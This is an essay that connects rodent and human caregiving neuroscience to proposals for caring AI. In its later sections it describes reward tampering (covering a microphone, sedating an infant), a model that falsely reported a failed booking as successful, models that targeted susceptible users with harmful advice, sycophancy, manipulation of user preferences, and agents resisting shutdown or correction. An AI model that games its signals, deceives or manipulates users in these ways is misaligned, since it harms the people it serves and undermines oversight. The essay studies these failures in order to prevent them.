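Stress can also suppress caregiving. In virgin female rats primed with hormones, delivering a stress hormone into the brain suppresses pup retrieval and grooming, and higher doses lead the rats to kill pups. Earlier experience with pups prevents the killing. Mothers are even more resilient. When a threat appears while a pup is exposed, a mother mouse tends to run to the pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing.

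In terms of the formula U = u + wW, the weight that a mouse's behaviour gives to a pup changes with her hormones, her hunger and what she has learned, unlike the constant 0.5 in Yoshida and Man's experiments. Protecting one individual can also mean violence towards others. Nursing mothers attack unfamiliar adults that come near the litter, and prolactin and oxytocin, which support nursing, also activate neurons that promote these attacks.

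### Care for other animals' young

In some mammal species, animals other than the parents help care for young, which makes the circuit a better model for concern about individuals besides one's own offspring than it would be if only parents cared. Jamieson and Kohl estimate that this happens in 30–50% of mammal species, but regularly in far fewer, mostly the 10–20% that breed cooperatively. Fathers contribute in only 3–5% of species.

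Mice start caring for pups abruptly between 14 and 15 days of age, without needing earlier social experience or ovarian hormones. Their galanin neurons start responding to pups at the same time, after immune cells in the brain have pruned the connections to those neurons. Since mothers, fathers, siblings and unrelated helpers can all care for pups in much the same way, Jamieson and Kohl argue that they probably share one basic circuit and differ in what activates it.

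Evidence from humans is less direct. In mothers, pictures and sounds of infants activate the VTA and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The response is often stronger for a mother's own child, and its strength correlates with measures of her attachment. *A Scientometric Review of Infant Cry and Caregiver Responsiveness* lists further responses in areas involved in understanding other people's feelings, preparing movements and regulating emotion. These findings are consistent with the rodent model, but brain imaging doesn't show whether a parent needs this activity in order to care. A mother's own child is also more familiar to her and more likely to hold her attention, which could explain some of the stronger response.

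### Did human altruism grow out of offspring care?

In *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013), the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed that the human urge to help strangers evolved from the mechanisms that make mammals protect their young. She took pup retrieval as her main model. On her account, people feel the urge most strongly when a victim is helpless, distressed, and in immediate need of aid that the onlooker knows how to give. Mengzi's child at the edge of a well meets all of these conditions, while an appeal for an irrigation project abroad meets few, even if the project would save more lives.

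Preston's model also includes the opposing tendency to avoid. A virgin rat may at first keep away from a strange pup, and a bystander who is frightened or doesn't know what to do may keep away from an accident. So the model explains failures to help as well as rescues. But some of its predictions also follow from simpler ideas. For example, people would probably help more when the need is obvious and the remedy is easy, whatever the origin of their concern.

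The strongest evidence that parenting and comforting share brain circuits comes from a 2026 study in *Nature* by Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* reports that mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults by grooming them, and that general sociability did not explain the link. When the researchers silenced neurons that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted adults less. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers* adds that pup grooming required neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) that had been active during comforting. The two groups of neurons only partly overlapped. A pathway from the MPOA to the ventral tegmental area controlled both behaviours, and dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens accompanied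 both.

The silencing experiments provide much stronger evidence than a finding that two activities involve the same region. Still, the mice groomed in both cases, so some of the shared neurons might serve grooming or friendly contact instead of concern for an animal in need. The MPOA's role in mating makes this more plausible. Even a fully shared circuit in present-day mice wouldn't establish that parental care came first and comforting evolved from it.

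Comforting can also arise through another neural pathway. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes mice that groomed cagemates in pain and licked their injuries. The behaviour depended on the hormone vasopressin, which acted on neurons in the central amygdala that project to the VTA. This is evidence against the idea that all comforting starts in the MPOA. It is weaker evidence against a common origin, because vasopressin also promotes maternal care in rats and both pathways lead to the VTA. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the study, notes that stress hormone levels fell in both animals, so the helper may benefit from comforting too.

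The two behaviours also seem to develop differently. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* describes mice that lived alone from weaning, at 21 days. As adults, they sniffed stressed mice normally but, unlike mice raised in groups, did not groom them more than unstressed ones. Care for pups, by contrast, appears a week before weaning and doesn't depend on earlier social experience. Preston could reply that an old circuit might need new learning before it responds to adults.

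Human data also fit poorly with the claim that people help because an ancient parental circuit engages the usual reward pathway. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2019) argue in *Separate Neural Systems Value Prosocial Behaviors and Reward*, a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies, that helping and ordinary reward involve different systems. However, the tasks people perform in scanners often involve sharing money, which has little in common with rescuing someone helpless, and the parental circuit's medial preoptic area (MPOA) is too small for most scans to measure reliably.

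Berendzen (2023), in *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis of prosocial behavior*, offers a broader alternative, in which prosocial values grow out of the capacity for lasting bonds of all kinds, including those between mates. Comparing species could help to test this against Preston's proposal. If comforting evolved from offspring care alone, it should appear in some species whose mothers care intensively but whose adults form no lasting bonds. If it depends on attachment more generally, it should be most common in species whose adults form lasting bonds with each other. Laboratory mice comfort cagemates but don't form lasting pairs, which fits Preston's proposal slightly better, although familiarity between cagemates may itself be a kind of bond.

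## From caregiving biology to artificial reward functions

Parental care is a rare case in which a stronger animal reliably works for the good of a weaker one, and several people have proposed copying it into machines. Christian notes that some of the earliest science fiction about long-term relations between people and machines already portrayed technology as a caregiver. The recent proposals differ in whether they would copy the pressures that lead animals to care, the brain's reward circuits, or a pattern of brain activity associated with empathy.

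### Recreating the caring drive

One proposal, posted on a forum for AI safety researchers, starts from the observation that a mother doesn't need any notion of spreading her genes to care for her baby. She wants good things to happen to the baby and uses her general intelligence to bring them about. The proposer suspects that evolution worked this way because a fixed list of caring routines would fail too easily when conditions changed. Stray animals raise young in modern cities, which are very different from the places where their instincts evolved, so the motive seems to persist even when surroundings change drastically.

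The proposer hopes to get a similar result from gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its score. An agent would first earn reward for its own survival. A weaker "baby" agent would then appear beside it, and all further reward would depend on how long the baby lived. If the agent seemed to care, researchers would look for the responsible parts of the network, damage them to see what changed, and try to redirect the motive to a different recipient. They would also look for an off switch, because many animals abandon their young in bad times and breed again later. The proposer expects no such switch to develop in an agent that only ever gets one baby.

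The proposal's weak point is its reward, because an agent trained to maximise the baby's survival time might do best by shutting the baby in a safe corner for life. The proposer concedes that survival time is only a proxy, and has no concrete reward design. The later steps are more valuable, because a researcher who could find and redirect the motive behind caring behaviour would learn far more than one who only observed the behaviour.

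### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton made his proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He argued that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thinks people should not try to dominate such a system. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to build AI that cares for people as a mother does. According to Entrepreneur, he did not know how to do this technically.

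He argued that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is a good argument about deliberate changes, but it doesn't cover accidental ones. An agent that ranks outcomes by U = u + wW will judge a change to its own code by the same formula, and a version of itself that ignored W would usually score worse. But a mouse's hormones alter how much pups matter to her without her choosing it, and an AI that rewrote its own code could lose the motive by mistake.

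Hinton's later remarks are more guarded. In October 2026, he questioned whether a protective disposition could persist in a system that can modify its own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). A month earlier, he said in an interview that even a very benevolent superintelligent AI would often take control away from people, because that would be the way to get things done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). This is a large concession, since the analogy's appeal was that the baby controls the mother.

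He still thinks AI has to care about people, but he also wants outside checks. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that he favours independent evaluators for AI models and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. When he repeated the maternal proposal in New York in 2026, it set off a dispute among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for prediction (TechNews, *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？*, 2026).

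### Care from vulnerability

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that care could develop in agents that can be damaged and can die, rather than being programmed directly.

In most simulations, nothing can harm the agent's sensors or its ability to act, and the program resets the agent after a failure. Living animals have neither protection. Christov-Moore and colleagues reason that an equally vulnerable agent would have to keep itself in working order, and that the best way to do so over the long run is to keep many options open. They measure these options as empowerment, which is zero for a dead agent because nothing it tries can change the outcome.

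Other agents can add to those options or take them away. Agents can often do more by pooling resources and information, so an agent can benefit from protecting its partner's ability to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that a vulnerable agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. If such an agent can predict a partner's behaviour and coordinate with it, the agent might come to treat the partner as part of itself and look after the partner's options along with its own.

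Christov-Moore and colleagues describe protecting a useful partner as instrumentally valuable, so this is instrumental concern. If a partner adds 3 bits to a weak robot's empowerment and rescuing the partner reduces it by 1 bit, the robot has reason to attempt the rescue. If the robot later becomes so capable that the partner adds only 0.1 bits, that reason disappears. Extending the robot's self to include the partner could produce something closer to ultimate concern, because the partner's options would then count directly. But only a reliable partner would qualify, and the people who most need care, such as toddlers and patients with dementia, are often unreliable.

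Christov-Moore and colleagues base their argument on other researchers' experiments. In one simulation, an agent with no explicit goal of helping gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. It did this when the pet's states were among those whose variety it was programmed to maximise. Yoshida and Man found that agents with bodily needs of their own neglected their partners unless their drives were coupled. This suggests that vulnerability is not enough to produce care, but it is not a full test, because those agents were not trying to maximise long-run empowerment and were reset after every episode.

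An agent that wants to survive may also resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept this risk because they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They expect a vulnerable agent to be wary of irreversible actions because it has learned how damaging they can be. That caution would protect people only from losses that the agent also counted as its own. The proposal would also deliberately give the agent a drive to survive, which is one of the two subgoals that Hinton wants maternal care to counteract.

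### How an innate circuit could recognise pain in someone else

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a much more detailed account of how a brain could produce concern for others. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, learns during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. Some of these circuits act like a reward function, making pain bad and making food good when the animal is hungry.

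A child gradually learns the concept "she is in pain", which is some pattern of activity in the cortex. The genes cannot specify that pattern in advance, so they cannot wire it to a drive. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Engineers face it too, because a neural network's concept of a person in pain is a pattern among millions of unlabelled numbers.

Byrnes proposes a solution with four ingredients:

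1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to simple patterns, such as the movement of a spider. Some respond to human faces, voices or ways of walking, and these turn on a signal that means "thinking of a conspecific", a member of the same species.
2. Predictors in the learning subsystem find out which thoughts tend to accompany an innate reaction, and can then trigger the reaction themselves. A person who hears that there is a spider behind her tenses up without seeing it. Likewise, the thought of an absent friend can turn on the conspecific signal.
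3. Attention controls what the predictors learn. When a spider appears, it seizes the attention of someone who was daydreaming about a pop star, so she learns to fear spiders and not the pop star.
4. One predictor learns to recognise the person's own feelings, and it learns only while she is attending to her own body. When she notices her friend Zoe, her attention leaves her body for a fraction of a second, and the part of the cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever fits her thoughts about Zoe. If Zoe looks distressed, the predictor signals distress.

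The steering subsystem then receives the distress signal and the conspecific signal together, which indicates that someone else is in distress. Yoshida and Man's helpers used a similar method when they trained a decoder on their own energy and applied it to a partner's face. Their program specified which face belonged to the partner, whereas Byrnes tries to explain how a brain could tell whose feeling it is.

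### Sympathy reward

Recognising distress does not yet make anyone want to relieve it. Byrnes suggests that this depends on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much the encounter seems to matter. He gives no equation, but the circuit amounts roughly to

r = a · f · p,

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the importance of the encounter. If Zoe's distress is p = −0.8 and she is a friend with f = 0.5, then at a = 1 the onlooker's reward is −0.4, and relieving Zoe's distress would remove this penalty. If Zoe is an enemy with f = −0.5, the reward is +0.4 and the onlooker enjoys her distress. Byrnes therefore calls this the compassion/spite circuit.

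Byrnes has since given separate names to the circuit's effects. Sympathy reward makes people want their friends, and others they admire, to feel good, while approval reward makes them want to be well thought of. He thinks one circuit produces both because it responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who is looking at you is usually thinking about you.

Sympathy reward alone would make an AI a poor carer, because it depends on how people seem to feel. Byrnes expects that a powerful AI with no other motive might drug everyone into bliss against their will. An AI that only wanted admiration might alter people's brains until they adored it. Byrnes would leave out spite, but he hopes that a mixture of sympathy and approval reward could work, because in humans approval reward also produces pride in being honest and helpful. He has changed his mind more than once about whether that pride would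 last in an AI too powerful to worry about getting caught, and now thinks it could, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

Byrnes is most confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels fairly good about his account of attention and of reading feelings, but he regards the compassion/spite circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. His locations for the proposed signals are guesses. The work on mice supports the idea of innate social drives in the hypothalamus, but it doesn't show that the brain reads feelings in the way he describes, because a pup's cry or smell could trigger care directly. Byrnes raises the same doubt about rats that free a trapped companion, since they may simply find a happy squeak rewarding.

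The theory is also hard to test. One reader pointed Byrnes to a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. The theory seems to predict that they would enjoy his suffering. Byrnes replied that people can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two. That may be true, but until someone can measure the friend–enemy setting independently of the reaction, almost any reaction will fit the theory. Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could settle whether the theory is right, because he could easily explain either result.

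### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) at the company AE Studio took a simpler idea from empathy research. In people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, activity in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy, overlaps more than usual between their own experiences and those of others. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. Carauleanu's group tried to make language models less deceptive by increasing a similar overlap inside them.

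They trained each model on pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob intends to steal the item and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. Training reduces

D = average of (A_self − A_other)²,

where A_self and A_other are the model's internal activations at one layer for the two prompts. The formula contains no reward for honesty.

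In the test, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which of two rooms it is in. Bob asks, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with a cheap object. Carauleanu and colleagues also used two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the models deceived Bob at least 98.8% of the time before training. The table gives the share of deceptive answers:

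| Model | Burglar test, before | Burglar test, prompted to be honest | Burglar test, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Asking for honesty had almost no effect, while the training greatly reduced deception. In the two larger models, the improvement carried over to the new scenarios, but scores on a standard test of general ability fell slightly, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5. The smallest model still deceived Bob in nearly every treasure hunt. In a workshop version of the paper, Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, rather than from 73.6% to 17.3%, so the starting rate is not a fixed property of the model.

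The models could have learned to answer honestly without any concern for Bob. A model that recommends a room to itself will name the one with the expensive object. Training it to process Bob's prompt in the same way encourages it to name that room to Bob as well, which happens to be the honest answer. Vaiana told a critic that the experiments show less deception than in the untrained models, and that the team had made no claim about how the method compares with others. This is a fair defence of the measurements, but it doesn't settle what the models learned. They did not simply confuse themselves with Bob, since every model still said where Bob thought an object was at least 95% of the time when the two had seen it in different places.

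In one reinforcement learning experiment, a blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal, and a red agent that could not tell them apart followed it. The blue agent earned reward for luring the red one to the fake landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues kept this reward but also trained the blue agent to have similar activations whether the red agent was nearby or out of range. The blue agent then behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But the easiest way to meet the added requirement is to ignore the red agent, which would prevent the deception but also keep the blue agent from noticing when the red one needs help.

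Overlap therefore removes a difference between self and other without giving the other's welfare any weight. A carer who loves cherry pie needs some of that difference, or she will serve it to someone who hates it. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future training could target a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's, which would bring the method closer to care.

### Comparing the designs with the brain

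The table compares these ideas and the earlier designs with parental care in rodents. It leaves out Hinton's proposal, which does not specify a mechanism.

| | What triggers the motive | What gates or opposes it | What is innate or built in, and what is learned | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental care in rodents | A pup's calls, smell and touch | Circuits for attack and avoidance; hunger and stress | Innate: the basic circuit. Learned: quicker retrieval, tolerance of cries | Nearby pups, often including a stranger's |
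| Byrnes's theory of human sympathy | The thought of someone and of how they seem to feel | Seeing them as an enemy reverses it; low stakes weaken it | Innate: detectors and reward circuit. Learned: concepts and predictors | Anyone who seems to be a person and a friend |
| Homeostatic coupling | The recipient's distance from a set point | The helper's own needs | Built in: set points and weight. Learned: how to help, sometimes how to read need | A partner the designer chooses |
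| Empowering a recipient | A chance to increase the recipient's options | Any other rewards | Built in: the measure. Learned: how to help | A recipient the designer chooses, or everyone present |
| Assistance game | Evidence of what the human wants | Nothing, since both share one payoff | Built in: the shared payoff. Learned: what the human wants | The human player |
| Vulnerable agents | A threat to a partner who affects the agent's own options | Helping that costs more options than it saves | Built in: vulnerability and self-maintenance. Learned: care | Useful or predictable partners |
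| Self-other overlap | No separate motive | A term that preserves other abilities, in the reinforcement learning test | Built in: the training pairs. Learned: similar representations | Others who resemble those in the training pairs |

Neuroscientists have found no single quantity in the brain that stands for the infant's welfare. A mother mouse responds to separate cues with separate actions, which together usually keep a pup alive. Each response can fail by itself, as when mother dogs reject pups that have been washed. Homeostatic coupling, empowerment and assistance games instead use one number to stand for the recipient's welfare. This lets an agent discover ways of helping that nobody programmed, because any action that improves the number is rewarded. But the agent ignores whatever the number omits, so a helper coupled only to its partner's energy would keep the partner well fed but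 do nothing to stop it from freezing.

The brain also has circuits that oppose care. In the artificial designs, care mostly competes with other rewards, so a hungry coupled helper may neglect its partner but has no motive to attack it. This is an advantage, since a male mouse may gain from killing pups in ways that an engineer has no reason to reproduce. A gate that reduces care can still be useful. Albarracin and colleagues' agents kept cooperating with partners who exploited them because nothing could lower the weight on the partner's payoff. But a gate that can also reverse the motive is dangerous. In the formula r = a · f · p, an engineer could prevent f from falling below zero, and the agent would then ignore an enemy's pain instead of enjoying it.

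### Are parents a good model?

The essay *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, whose author is a mother of two, argues that the instinct is less dependable than Hinton assumes. It gives way to exhaustion and fades as children grow, and some mothers use the language of concern to dominate. One commenter replied that mothers fail partly because they get tired and want other things, and that a designer could leave out both. Research on mice partly supports this reply, because virgin males, which normally attack pups, care for them once they lose the sense that triggers the attacks. But a useful AI would have other tasks, and these would compete with care much as hunger does in a mouse.

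The selectivity of parental care is harder to remove by design. In Hinton's analogy, all of humanity is the baby, but a mother's care evolved for a few young at a time, and a nursing mouse attacks strangers that come near her litter. An AI that was similarly protective of its own user could be dangerous to everyone else. A designer would have to decide whom the AI should care for, or limit what it may do to bystanders for the sake of those it cares for.

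Evolution favoured parents whose offspring survived, whether or not the parents were kind. Parental love is still not a calculation about descendants, just as Wang and colleagues' agents did not pursue the group score for which their motive had evolved. This difference between what selection favours and what an agent wants is also a reason for caution, because training an AI to be helpful could likewise produce a motive aimed at something else. The forum proposer accepts this and says it is an obvious error to call people aligned with evolution.

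The most serious objection is that parents overrule their children. Commenters on the essay worried that even a successful AI mother would keep humanity in permanent infancy. A baby can summon its mother by crying but cannot stop her from giving it a bath. Defenders can answer that good carers work towards the child's independence, as in Kleiman-Weiner's model. Gopnik, who also proposes caregivers as a model for AI, counts babysitters and preschool teachers as caregivers along with parents, and a preschool teacher expects her pupils to move on. But children eventually catch up with their carers, while people might never catch up with a superintelligent AI.

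One commenter proposed the housecat as the best example of a weaker animal that has won over a more intelligent one, largely by exploiting human parental instincts. Many owners are devoted to their cats, but they decide what the cats eat, whether they go outside and whether they can breed. Another commenter joked that in some other world, Confucian scholars are debating how to give AI filial piety. Filial piety may be the better model, because an adult who looks after a frail parent is stronger than the parent but still owes respect to the parent's wishes. Neuroscience offers much less help with this model, since the caregiving circuits that researchers have mapped in most detail are for the care of the young.

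## Keeping the drive aimed at the person, not at a signal

No carer observes another being's welfare directly. A mother mouse responds to calls and smells, Yoshida and Man's helper responded to an expression that it had learned to decode, and language models learn from ratings. Let W be the recipient's welfare, and let the agent observe

o = O(W, x),

where x is everything else that affects the observation, such as where the agent is, whether its sensors work and how the recipient expresses a need. The reward function turns the observation into an estimate of welfare, Ŵ(o), and the agent earns

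r = w·Ŵ(o) − c(a),

where c(a) is the cost of its action. Welfare itself does not appear in this reward. Improving W usually raises the estimate, but changing x can raise it too, and the agent earns as much either way.

### Soothing and silencing

Suppose a robot looks after an infant who is crying because he is hungry. The robot earns 10 points for an hour in which its microphone picks up no crying, minus the effort it spends:

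| Action | Effort | Reward | Does the infant get enough milk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed him | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Go to a distant room | 0.5 | 9.5 | No |
| Cover the microphone | 1 | 9 | No |
| Sedate him | 1.5 | 8.5 | No |
| Accustom him to wanting less milk | 2 | 8 | No |

Soothing and silencing both earn 10 points before effort is subtracted, so the robot chooses whichever action takes the least effort, and feeding ranks last. Raising the reward from 10 points to 1,000 would not help, because every action's score would rise by the same amount.

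Going to a distant room is a way of looking away from distress, and people do this too. After his story of the king and the ox, Mengzi remarked that gentlemen keep away from the kitchen because they cannot bear to eat an animal once they have heard its cries. The gentlemen have some concern for animals, or they would have no reason to stay away, but they can satisfy that concern by not hearing the cries.

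*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the information that reaches the reward function from tampering with the function itself. In the paper's example of tampering with information, an agent that should collect diamonds can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The nursery robot would tamper with information by covering the microphone, and with the function by rewriting its software to award 10 points every hour. Similarly, rats in a 1954 experiment could press a lever to stimulate their own brains' reward areas, and some neglected to eat and sleep.

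Sedation changes the infant's signals but leaves the robot's hearing and software intact. Recipients can also produce misleading signals themselves. A cuckoo lays her egg in another bird's nest (brood parasitism), and the chick pushes out the host's eggs or young. A reed warbler will then feed the chick until it is several times her own size. Her eyes and ears work normally. She feeds the cuckoo chick because it begs, and begging was a reliable guide to her own chicks' hunger.

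Getting the infant used to less milk is the hardest of these failures to detect. He is content, and the robot perceives this correctly. But he has learned to want less milk than he needs, so satisfying his wants no longer serves his welfare.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues' main remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent use its present reward function to score the outcomes it predicts. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, including those from a function it has altered. With the remedy, if the robot considers rewriting its software, it predicts that the infant will go on crying within earshot. Its present function gives that outcome no reward, so the robot has no reason to make the change.

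The remedy can make an agent protect a mistaken reward function. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the agent is initially rewarded for collecting rocks, although its user wants diamonds, and visiting the user would correct the reward function. An agent that accounts for how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

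Neither version stops the nursery robot from covering its microphone. The current function scores the microphone's reading, and the robot correctly predicts that a covered microphone will record silence. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. A robot that has covered its microphone still believes the infant is crying, so covering it doesn't improve the score.

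Scoring beliefs also removes the advantage of looking away. Suppose the robot earns 10 times the probability it assigns to the infant not being hungry, and it thinks hunger is 50% likely. If it never checks, it earns 5. If it can check without a penalty, it finds him content half the time and earns 10. The other half of the time it feeds him and earns 7, so the average is 8.5.

The change from crying to hunger matters in that example because a reward function that scored beliefs about crying would still reward sedation, since the robot would correctly believe that the infant was quiet. The designer therefore has to specify the need, and the function has to identify it among the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward function. The protection also depends on the agent choosing actions by predicting their results. A robot that covered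 its microphone by accident and learned from the silence that followed could acquire the habit without planning to tamper.

An assistance game offers another defence, because a robot that knows it has sedated the infant cannot treat his silence as evidence of what he wants. But Everitt and colleagues note that the usual assumption that people behave roughly rationally does not hold for signals the robot has corrupted. They also warn that an agent with a strong incentive to gather evidence might interrogate people by force.

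### Combining several signals

A designer could add a second measurement, such as how much milk has left the bottle. Suppose each measurement is worth up to 10 points and the robot earns their average, minus effort. Feeding still earns 7. Leaving the room now earns 4.5, covering the microphone 4, and sedating the infant 3.5, because the bottle stays full. But the robot can earn 8.5 by covering the microphone and pouring the milk down the sink, which takes 0.5 points of extra effort. Extra signals help only when faking all of them takes more effort than caring does, so a measurement like the infant's weight is more useful than another microphone.

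Reed warblers decide how much food to bring by combining two signals, the area of open mouths in the nest and the rate of begging calls. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, but it makes up for this by calling as fast as a whole brood. Adding signals lets a surplus in one compensate for a shortage in another. A designer could avoid this by rewarding a robot for the lower of two measurements, but one faulty sensor could then reduce its reward to zero.

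Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a combination of signals on Meta AI, a working chatbot. Its users can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 increased actual hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%.

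The other rewards limited the side effects but did not prevent them. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the tone became more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, the model repeatedly ended its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" This exploited a weakness in the signal, since people often use hearts to close a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues' remedy was to balance the weights more carefully, which reduces the reward for such tricks but does not make hearts a better measure of welfare.

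### Waiting before judging

Delaying the reward works better in the nursery example. If the robot were rewarded for the weight the infant gained over a week, feeding him would be its best option, because none of the shortcuts makes him grow. To get the reward without feeding him, the robot would have to tamper with the scales.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary training, evaluators rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation, when the shopper can only guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. The paper's method, hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before the rating, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed. Language models played the shoppers during training.

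Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use pre-written replies from two versions of a small language model, Llama 3 8B. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The measure of actual benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

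| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so they did not show that one chatbot was leaving people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The experiment is good evidence for delayed judgement when the relevant outcome appears soon and is easy to check. It is less helpful for harms that take years to emerge, because simulating those requires a model that can predict them. The experiment also favoured hindsight because the researchers assigned each shopper a fixed requirement, so the chatbot could mislead people about the television but could not change what they needed from it.

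### When the helper can change what someone wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study helpers that can change what people want. In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. A system that plans three steps ahead and adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

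The obvious alternatives change whose judgement counts:

| Who judges the system | What the system has reason to do |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | Convert him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob as he is at the end | Convert him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone, but keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
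| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leave him alone, and give up on improving his views |
| Every version of Bob that could exist | Nothing, because the versions disagree |

This is why the earlier remedies work poorly when a system can influence preferences. Delayed judgement relies on Bob's opinion at the end, when he is grateful for his conversion. Extra signals don't help much either, because the converted Bob clicks, gives high ratings and returns the next day. Judging by his present wants prevents the conversion but locks in whatever he happens to want now. It can even make a person miserable. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, even though each step is worth −10 by his new standards.

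The same problem arises in an assistance game if the human's wants can change. A robot rewarded for satisfying whatever she wants at each moment has an incentive to steer her towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

A carer cannot avoid the problem by leaving wants alone, because every way of raising an infant shapes what he will want. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That baseline is reasonable for Bob, but an infant whose carer did nothing would die. They also note that their mathematics does not separate good influence from bad. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who dreads exercise until someone persuades him to take it up. A designer therefore has to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic about this, because people often help each other acceptably without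 a theory of how to do it.

### Training on users' approval

An early demonstration with language models is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), which trained Llama 3 8B to earn positive feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book travel with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to change what users wanted, by talking them out of their trips.

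In another task, users described temptations such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them gave positive feedback when the model encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. In a version with 10% susceptible users, the model almost always justified harmful advice in its written reasoning by appealing to the user's well-being, so its caring language was not evidence that it cared. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiments show that training can produce such targeting, but not how often it happens in products.

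Sycophancy is a milder and much more common way to earn approval without improving welfare. A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them when they need to hear something else. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. On posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

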